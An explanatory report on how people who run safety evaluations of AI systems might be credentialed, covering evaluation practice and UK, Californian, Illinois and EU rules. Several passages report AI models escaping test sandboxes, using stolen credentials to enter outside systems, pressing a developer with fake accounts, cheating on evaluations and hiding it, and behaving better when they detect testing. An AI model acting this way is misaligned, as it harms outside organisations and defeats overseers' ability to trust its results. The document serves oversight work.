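# Credentialing standards for people who conduct safety evaluations of AI systems

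## What AI safety evaluators do and what a credential would certify

AI safety evaluators test AI systems, or examine evidence about them, to judge whether the systems are safe. They mostly test large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance whether it could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others check how it behaves when left to work on its own, such as whether it lies or takes actions nobody asked for. Evaluators may also examine the developer's safety procedures.

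Companies and legislators increasingly rely on the findings of AI safety evaluators, but anyone can work as one. Evaluators have no credential comparable to a surgeon's or an airline pilot's, meaning a formal recognition that a person is fit to do a kind of work. What such a credential should certify depends on what evaluators do.

### One evaluation from start to finish

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. They agreed on five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

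An evaluation team first has to choose its tests. A biology evaluation is meant to establish roughly whether a model would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the team uses substitutes, such as asking the model to answer written questions about laboratory method, correct a faulty protocol or plan an experiment. A team worried about the model's behaviour chooses different tests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the organisation tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 for strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming", which is roughly the covert pursuit of a goal that the model picks up from the test materials. It compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. The developer may set the broad risk areas and let outside teams use their own methods,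 as OpenAI did for GPT-5 when it arranged assessments of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

Then the team runs the tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that researchers often get a single connection to the model, with a cap on use, which they share with other testers. Much of the skill at this stage is in elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a system to show its full ability. A model that fails a bare question may succeed on the tenth try, or once it can run code. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model or the evaluator was weak.

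Interpreting results is harder still. METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do without human help, found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have mistaken the cheating for ability. Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested, known as evaluation awareness, and may behave better because of it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators now have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave outside testing. Even honest results may not generalise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another non-profit, told NPR that it is difficult to be sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the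 test.

The evaluator's last step is to report the results. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites. Others have their results published only in the developer's "system card", the document that accompanies a new model, often with little detail about their methods. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. This procedure can leave large gaps in what the public sees. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. When their report came out on 5 November 2026, Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked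 out. Should they be?* (2026). Part of an evaluator's job is to tell readers how well the remaining evidence supports the report's conclusions.

A credential would have to certify a person's judgement at each of these stages. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for experienced evaluators to show that they can design an evaluation, apply methods, interpret results and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. The last of these skills is the easiest to leave out of an examination, but it may matter most after four days with a model. The credential would not certify the model, and it would not certify the test either, since the paper points out that a person can properly apply a method that cannot support the claim.

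### Who does the work, and how few they are

At the end of 2026, evaluators work for four kinds of employer. AI developers have their own testing staff. Governments have institutes, of which Britain's AI Security Institute is the best known. It depends on early access to American models, which the Trump administration had blocked and then allowed again in October, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. In November New York launched a state programme with more than 80 scientists, though they can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The third kind is small specialist groups, mostly non-profit, such as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio. The fourth is commercial firms, from start-ups such as Vals AI to the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business,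 Faculty, does this work.

The external part of this workforce is very small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If METR is among the larger specialists, as its funding suggests, these figures imply at most two thousand people, and probably far fewer, excluding the big consultancies.

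A lack of money does not seem to be limiting the number of evaluators. According to CNBC, METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described struggling to hire enough researchers, Business Standard reported.

The same people also have ties to several organizations in the field. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a hostile but specific account, gives the example of a METR board member and former chief operating officer who had earlier been a founding adviser at Transluce. Robin Bloomfield, who came to AI evaluation from nuclear safety, gave NPR the less suspicious explanation that people with the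 necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. On either account, anyone designing a credential faces the practical difficulty that, in its first years, the people able to write the examination will largely be those who ought to take it.

### Why evaluators drew attention in autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated internal test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that they found an unknown software flaw that let them onto the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of AI agents eventually joined the attack, which lasted several days. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic later disclosed that Claude models had reached outside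 organisations' real systems from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Because the harm came from testing, before any release, an evaluator's competence includes running tests safely as well as getting accurate results.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access much like an employee's. They can watch training and question staff, while ordinary outside testers see a nearly finished model for a few days. Anthropic named Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. At the end of September, six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

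OpenAI's arrangements came in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company whose researchers will analyse models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter visit, of six weeks, to examine the quality of OpenAI's own evaluations.

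Researchers had meanwhile asked for rules. On 18 September a coalition of evaluation organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the signatories. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed by October, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The letter has five conditions:

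- independence from the developer, including full editorial control;
- several evaluation organisations, covering different risks and viewpoints;
- openness about methods, access and findings;
- protection from retaliation;
- access equal to that of the developer's own highly privileged staff.

Competence comes up only in the second condition, which calls for organisations with deep relevant technical expertise. The signatories proposed no way to establish that a particular person has it.

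Lawmakers have also concentrated on organisations, usually through independent verification organisations (IVOs). Kalkar and colleagues describe an IVO as a licensed outside body of experts that judges impartially whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. In September, California passed one law that lets the state recognise such organisations and another that sets up a register of AI auditors.

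### Five kinds of credential

In professional regulation, "licensed", "registered", "certified" and "accredited" mean different things, though brochures use them almost interchangeably. Only some of these terms concern a person's ability.

| Credential | What it is | Familiar example | What a buyer still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of completion | A course provider's record that someone finished a course | The certificate at the end of an online course | Whether the person can do the work |
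| Certification | A body's statement, after assessment, that a person meets a set standard of competence; usually voluntary, with periodic renewal | Board certification of an American cardiologist | Whether the standard covers the job in hand |
| Licence | Legal permission without which a person may not do the work | A US state's licence to practise medicine | How far above the legal minimum the holder stands |
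| Registration | Entry on an official list, with or without proof of competence | The tax authority's number that every paid US tax preparer must hold, for which there is no examination | Whether anyone checked the person's ability |
| Accreditation | An outside body's confirmation that an organisation is competent and impartial | Accreditation of a hospital laboratory by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service | Who in the organisation did the work, and how well |

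Specialists also use "certification" and "accreditation" inconsistently. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines certification as recognition of professionals and accreditation as an assessment of organisations, but its summary of findings discusses the "accreditation or certification" of professionals. The study is based on interviews with 15 people in and around AI assurance, the wider trade of measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy.

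Confusing licensing, certification and accreditation does little harm in medicine, because a board-certified American cardiologist also has a state licence and trained in an accredited programme. A patient who mixes up the three still sees a trained cardiologist. Credentials in AI evaluation don't build on one another in this way. For example, a hospital might want someone to test a chatbot that will advise patients, and find a firm that advertises state registration, accreditation and certified staff. All three claims could be true even if nobody at the firm has ever tested a model. The registration may mean only that the firm is on a list, the accreditation may cover the inspection of management paperwork, and the staff may have earned their certificates in a short course on AI policy.

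In the arrangement Kalkar and colleagues describe, an accrediting body would check the certifying body, the certifying body would assess individual evaluators, and an IVO would keep its official status only while its staff held current certificates. Each term would then have one meaning, and a buyer could trace a firm's claim to a named person who had passed an assessment.

### The missing certifying body

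None of that chain is in place. Kalkar and colleagues, writing in November 2026, conclude that "neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist". They add that the field lacks agreed curricula, proficiency testing (cases whose right answer the organiser already knows) and professional codes of conduct. They belong to organisations that work in AI evaluation and want the profession to grow, so they have some interest in pointing to a gap. But others with different interests describe much the same situation. Anthropic, which would have preferred to have a standard to cite when it brought in Accenture, acknowledged that there were none for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, according to CNBC. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit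 evaluators, which suggests that none is operating yet. The European Commission has taken a step towards criteria but is still well short of an examination. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on a workshop about what qualifications such evaluators should have.

At least one certificate has come onto the market since. On 20 November the training company EC-Council (2026) launched the Certified AI Governance Auditor, which it advertises as the industry's first hands-on certification in AI governance audit. Candidates audit a fictional enterprise, control by control, and sit a supervised open-book examination. To qualify, they need either the official training and two years of relevant experience, or a recognised credential or equivalent experience in a field such as audit, compliance or information security. The certification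 assesses a real skill, checking whether a company does what its policies and the relevant frameworks require, but SecureBio's work with Astra required a different one. A governance auditor can confirm that a developer ran the biological tests it promised without being able to tell whether the model failed them because it lacked the knowledge or because the testers gave up too early.

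## Choosing whether to credential people, firms or methods, and with what legal force

Before writing a syllabus, the designer of a credential has to decide whether it will attach to a person, a firm or a method of testing, and how far the law will back it. The weakest form is an open register, which anyone can join by supplying some information. A voluntary certificate is stronger, and a licence is the strongest. EC-Council's certificate and California's new register of AI auditors differ on both points. The certificate goes to a person, and nobody has to hold it. Auditors supply a business name to join the register, and from 2029 those who aren't on it may not sell certain audits.

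### What speaks for each combination

The argument for certifying people is that evaluations go wrong in judgments that policy manuals don't cover, such as how many attempts a team with four days to test a model should allow before it records a failure. People also take their skill with them when they leave, so an organisation of 30 or 50 staff can lose most of its competence in a specialty when two or three senior evaluators go, while its accreditation still has years to run.

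Firms control things that an individual evaluator cannot. An evaluator cannot guarantee that a developer's secrets are safe on her employer's servers, or that her employer will refuse a fee that depends on the result. Evaluation is also teamwork. A biology evaluation may need a virologist and a software engineer, neither of whom could do the other's work, and only the firm can ensure that both take part.

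Certifying a method makes results easier to compare. If two firms follow the same approved procedure, a difference between two models' scores is more likely to come from the models. But procedures become outdated quickly in this field, and one that worked on last year's models may reveal little about a model that recognises the test.

As for legal force, an open register of people would let complaints follow an evaluator from one employer to the next. A register of firms would let buyers look up firms and let the state contact them. A register of methods would list tests whose limits are known, which would help evaluators but not discipline them.

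A voluntary certificate suits a field that still disagrees about good practice, because employers can ignore a bad examination. The same is true of voluntary accreditation for firms and a quality mark for methods, though a small firm may not be able to afford either. The danger is that nobody will bother to get a certificate unless buyers insist on it, and at present developers usually choose their own evaluators.

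Only a licence can stop an incompetent person from working, but it can also keep out competent people, and the field is too small to lose many of them. Lawmakers would also have to define evaluation narrowly enough that a student who probes a public chatbot for flaws doesn't commit an offence. Licensing firms instead of individuals avoids much of this, since a government could inspect a few dozen organisations one by one without regulating the student. Requiring a specific method by law is the hardest option to defend, because a developer that knows the exact test in advance can train its model to pass.

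### Britain puts people first

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) compares three ways of raising quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms. The government concluded that work on individuals has the greatest potential in the near term.

The roadmap reached its conclusion largely by ruling out the alternatives. Best practice in testing AI is still forming, so a quality mark on a process might imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and firms would find a certified process slow to change. Assurance firms also combine several procedures to suit each client, which makes it hard to define what the mark covers. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average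 and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

The government saw no easy way to write general accreditation requirements for firms whose services differ so much. Accreditors also have few technical standards to check firms against. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service was piloting a narrow form of accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which is very different from testing a model.

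Certifying people has a similar problem. The UK government concedes that nobody yet knows exactly which combination of skills an assurance professional needs. Still, a description of skills can outlast any particular test procedure, and it also helps with the shortage of skilled staff. Assurance firms reported that they could not find people with the full range of skills, and many train their auditors in-house because available courses are expensive or of little practical use. A recognised credential would give newcomers a goal to work towards. The roadmap's example is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of professional competence and separate specialisms within it.

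The government did not introduce a licence. It thought that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard straight away might be premature, and gave the preparatory work to a consortium. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, support a framework of skills and competencies, and map the information that assurance providers need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme is to follow. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, which leads the consortium, had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered.

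"Registration" means something more demanding in the British roadmap than in California, where an auditor only has to fill in a form. The roadmap uses the word for a scheme in which a regulated authority assesses a person's existing skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards.

The roadmap suggests starting with auditing because it is relatively mature and has a particular role in independent verification. That is a sensible way to start a scheme, but evaluators of frontier models would have to wait. The government counts 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 people in British AI assurance, several times the likely number of external frontier evaluators worldwide. Research for the government with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also found that "auditor" covers two different jobs: governance audit, which relies on leadership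 and strategy, and technical assessment, which requires deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. A first certificate built around governance audit would resemble EC-Council's and would not cover the people who test models for sabotage or biological knowledge.

### What California's two laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that made the state the first in the US to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors and SB 813 is voluntary, but neither sets a test of individual competence.

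Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so checking whether a developer followed its framework would probably count. Testing whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen probably would not count unless the test was part of such a check. Much of the work that SecureBio and Apollo Research do may therefore not require registration.

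To register, an auditor supplies contact details, a list of the laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words, any relevant certifications it holds and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and describe the basis for any claim that its protocols are accurate, reliable or valid. An auditor with no certifications can still register. The law therefore makes registration compulsory, as a licence would be, but sets the entry requirements of an open register.

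The closest the law comes to a competence test is requiring the registered auditor, usually a firm, to ensure that the individuals on an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" to perform it, including any specialised expertise. A collective standard suits teamwork, but the firm judges its own team, and one strong member can cover for several weak ones. The agency could tighten this later, because the law lets it adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence. It could use that power to introduce a certificate for individual evaluators without a new statute.

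The only individual credential that carries weight in AB 1405 is an accountancy licence. If a registered auditor holds a licence from the California Board of Accountancy and follows the profession's standards, the law deems it to have met the rules on independence and competence. Those standards include professional competence and due care, so an honest accountant would decline a job beyond her ability, but people can earn the licence without ever testing an AI model.

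The independence rules are more exact than the competence rules:

- An auditor may not take an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, though a reasonable fee does not count as such an interest.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including systems or controls that it designed or operated for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
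- Individuals may not seek or negotiate a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit.

The July 2025 version of the bill would have required an auditor to wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets an evaluator begin job talks with the developer as soon as her part in the audit is over. This is a considerable concession because evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool.

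SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating them. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an organisation employs or engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". The law doesn't define "sufficient" and leaves the agency to decide how organisations would prove it. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use, so the state will look at methods as well as firms. The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must cover conduct that reasonably calls an organisation's competence into question.

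The law states that developers may build, deploy and operate AI systems without hiring an IVO. Their incentive to hire one is that if someone claims in court that their AI caused harm, having had an audit under a standard identified by the state is relevant, though not conclusive. A much earlier version of the bill would have gone further and presumed that a developer with a certified model had exercised reasonable care.

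Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027. The agency therefore has a few months to decide what "sufficient technical expertise" means.

### The objection that a register is premature

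The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed AB 1405 from the start. They argued that the bill would impose third-party auditing before comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight existed, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025). They expected costly and inconsistent audits that would damage trust in the technology and in auditing, and complained of a lack of meaningful professional requirements. They preferred to encourage voluntary audits and self-assessment first.

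The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length a letter in which the same coalition says what it wants from auditors. They should be "standards-based and standards-bound professionals" with certification to confirm their expertise, and should face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct or negligence. The coalition appears to be asking for a credential that nobody has created.

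Supporters replied that the bill was meant to come early. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that it would put oversight of auditors in place in case state law later required audits, which it did not at the time. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, argued that new markets attract people to fill the gap and that the state may as well help by listing auditors' experience and qualifications in one place. TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic fairness, argued that a new field needs structure and standards to grow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treated the Chamber's letter as a reason for the bill, arguing that if the obstacle to auditing was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, the state should create one.

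SB 813 was supposed to be that framework, and the industry called it premature as well. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to the bill's author on 25 August that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for an IVO. It did not require minimum experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or independent validation of methods. Amendments the day before had removed the commission that would have run the system and the instruction to develop state safety standards, and the Alliance welcomed those cuts. Its support for them may weaken its complaint about missing standards, although it does argue consistently for international standards over Californian ones.

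The objectors are right that buyers may take a registration number to mean more than that an auditor has registered. AB 1405 makes this more likely by requiring auditors to display the number on all their advertising, while the notice that registration is not an endorsement has to appear only on the agency's website. The objectors' wider fear of bad compulsory audits did not apply to the bill, which required no company to have an audit. Lawmakers also addressed some of the criticism by moving the start from 2027 to 2029 and adding the duty to staff audits competently. The remaining disagreement is about whether the profession or the register should come first. The Chamber wanted the profession first, while supporters doubted that one would form without a register. The supporters' view has some support, because years passed without anyone building a certifying body.

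### What the governor's experts recommended

Newsom's September order also brought together four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. The recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they call for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

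According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the proposal would have the state license IVOs and let it revoke the licences of those that fail to maintain enough independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider having officials assign evaluations, so that AI companies no longer choose who examines them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that they keep getting work.

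This would turn SB 813's voluntary designation into legal permission, but the licence would still belong to an organisation, and the recommendations as reported include no examination for its staff. But if an organisation can lose its licence for weak expertise, the state will need a way to measure expertise, and counting certified staff is one of the few methods that would stand up to an appeal. These are still proposals. Legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra singled out incident reporting and shutdown powers when he promised quick action.

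### Illinois, Washington and the European Union

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and by July Governor J. B. Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill, developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which will be difficult because the field has few of either. The bill's rules on naming people are more useful. The report must list everyone who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results.

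Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and standards of practice, and suspend or revoke licences. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO to verify their compliance twice a year. Like California's experts, Obernolte and Trahan would license the organisation and leave the question of who is competent to a later rule. Anthropic's policy framework, published the same month, also proposed exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators.

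The European Union comes closest to describing a qualified person. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. They can show this expertise through qualifications such as a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published or widely used evaluation method; or three years of applied work in a relevant field. Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk area, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security. These are signs of experience, and nobody examines the candidate. The developer decides whether a team meets the criteria, and may go ahead without outside evaluators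 if it searches for qualified ones and finds none.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What "qualified" means | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK roadmap | Individuals in AI assurance, probably auditors first; voluntary | Whatever the consortium's competence framework comes to require | No date for certification |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit | On the register, with a team that is "collectively" competent in the auditor's own judgement | 1 January 2029 |
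| California SB 813 | Organisations that apply to be IVOs; voluntary | "Sufficient technical expertise" among staff, under criteria the agency has yet to write | Criteria due 1 January 2028 by law, 1 May 2027 by executive order |
| California expert group | All IVOs, through a licence | Enough independence and expertise to keep the licence | Only if the legislature acts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Third parties that audit large frontier developers | Work that follows generally accepted auditing standards | Every year, once in force |
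| Great American AI Act (draft) | IVOs, through a federal licence | Qualifications that a federal centre would set | Twice a year, if Congress passes it |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluation teams used by companies that signed | Research, a published method or three years' relevant work, as examples | Since August 2025 |

The Illinois signature may be the easiest place to attach a personal credential. A legislature could license the firm, let it choose the mix of virologists and engineers each job needs, and require only the person who signs the report to hold a current certificate. At most a few hundred people would need certification. The requirement would not apply to the student with the chatbot, and the signatory could lose the certificate if the evidence did not support the report's conclusion.

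## How evaluating an AI system differs from clinical assessment, psychological testing and auditing

Psychologists, doctors and accountants can lose their credentials over conclusions they sign, and anyone designing a credential for AI evaluators will want to borrow their rules. Some of those rules depend on facts about people and companies that aren't true of AI models. Psychologists who give intelligence tests, for example, assume that the person tested will be much the same next year.

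### Three familiar assessments and one AI evaluation

Psychologists usually measure an adult's intelligence with a published test such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. For the fourth edition, from 2008, the publisher tested 2,200 Americans aged 16 to 90. Their results became the norms, which psychologists use to compare a person's score with those of other people. A manual sets the wording of the questions, the time limits and the point at which to stop. The publisher also reports the test's reliability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistent its scores are. Scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a reliability of 0.98 gives a standard error of 15 × √(1 − 0.98), or about 2 points. A psychologist can therefore report that the true score behind a result of 100 probably lies between 96 and 104.

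A doctor who suspects a heart attack takes a history, records the heart's electrical activity and measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The usual cut-off is the level that 99% of healthy people stay below. She repeats the test a few hours later, because a rising level points to fresh damage, and considers other causes of a high level, such as kidney disease. Scans and the patient's progress over the next few days often show whether she was right.

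A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against standards that somebody else wrote. She decides how large an error must be to matter to investors, tests a sample of transactions and asks the bank directly for the balances. Her opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the test 43 times with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to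 Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic had no table of norms to show whether nine runs in 43 is high, so they could only compare Mythos 5 with other models. Both found it the most aggressive of those they tested.

| | Intelligence test | Heart attack diagnosis | Financial audit | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the result is compared with | Norms from a sample of people | Levels in healthy people | Accounting standards | Other models, or a threshold that the developer often sets |
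| Who writes the test | A specialist publisher | Manufacturers and laboratories | Standard setters write the rules; the auditor designs the checks | Often the evaluator |
| How the subject can distort it | By faking or not trying | Hardly at all | By hiding or forging records | By recognising the test, cheating or underperforming |
| When the truth comes out | Partly, through later performance | Often within days | Sometimes, after a collapse or a correction | Rarely |

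### No stable population to supply norms

Test norms are useful only for people who belong to the population used to set them. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody would give young children the SAT, a university admissions test, because it was designed for older adolescents.

It is hard to say what the equivalent population of AI models would be. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that researchers disagree even about whether one model is an individual or a population, since a prompt can make it answer as many different characters. In addition, a few companies build most of the leading models, and models from the same company share data and training methods. An evaluator might therefore learn little more from twenty models than from five.

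Any norms would also soon be out of date. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off environment), where most of the tasks can be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure fell to 21% for Mythos 5.1, released in September, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. An evaluator who applied the September figure to the November model would have overstated its rate almost sevenfold.

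Evaluators sometimes test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out that METR had received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators state the version, purpose and setting to which each finding applies, and reassess the system after an update. They also warn against applying a finding to a different group of users or a different workflow, whereas a psychologist doesn't have to retest a client because he has changed jobs.

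### A weak tester finds a safe model

In May 2026 AISI reported that a new version of Claude Mythos had completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). At that rate, an evaluator who made one attempt would have a 70% chance of recording a failure, and one who made five would have a 17% chance of recording only failures.

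Elicitation depends on how many tokens a model can use, as well as how many attempts it gets. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI capped the tasks behind its estimates of progress at 2.5 million tokens, which made models easier to compare but understated what they could do. It has used up to 100 million tokens in experiments, and expects larger budgets and better supporting software to raise performance further. Some of the limits that evaluators report therefore result from the evaluator's token budget.

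Errors of this kind all make a model look weaker than it is, and a developer who wants to release the model has little reason to question a reassuring result. Doctors also miss things, but a doctor's effort doesn't change the troponin level in a blood sample.

Standardized administration, one of psychology's basic rules, is dangerous if AI evaluators copy it without thought. The Wechsler manual specifies what the examiner says and forbids hints, so that every client gets the same help. But a person who wants to misuse a model will keep rephrasing the question and giving hints. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do has to try just as hard, even if that makes each test slightly different. If the evaluator instead wants to know how the model usually behaves, heavy prompting is a problem because it may produce conduct that no ordinary user would ever see.

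Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and found that all five cheated. They looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions and probed the evaluation software. When researchers asked afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

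A competent evaluator therefore has to read the records of successes as well as failures.

### Testing thousands of copies

AI evaluators have a large advantage over psychologists because they can repeat a test without practice affecting the results. A person who takes the same intelligence test twice in a month tends to do better the second time. An evaluator can start each run with a fresh copy of the model, which has no memory of earlier runs, and can repeat the test as often as her budget allows.

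The AISI test shows why an evaluator should repeat a test. Unsanctioned behaviour appeared in nine of 43 runs, so a single run would have had about a four-in-five chance of missing it. Thirteen runs would have had a 95% chance of catching it at least once, assuming the runs were independent.

Ruling out rare misbehaviour takes far more runs. If an evaluator sees no misbehaviour in *n* runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After 43 clean runs, it could be as high as about 7%. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, she would need about 3,000 clean runs, and misbehaviour at that rate would occur every day in a model with millions of users. A credentialed evaluator should be able to do this calculation and know that a clean result from a handful of runs is very weak evidence about rare events.

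Repeating a test also shows how much single results vary. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a study of how well AI agents work with others, only 80% of single runs led to the same verdict in all three repeats of the test. Averaging over the repeats removed most of the noise.

Averaging a model's answers removes only random error. An evaluator who asks a model the same written question about laboratory method a thousand times learns very precisely how it answers that question, but not whether it could help someone in a laboratory.

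### Whether the test measures the right thing

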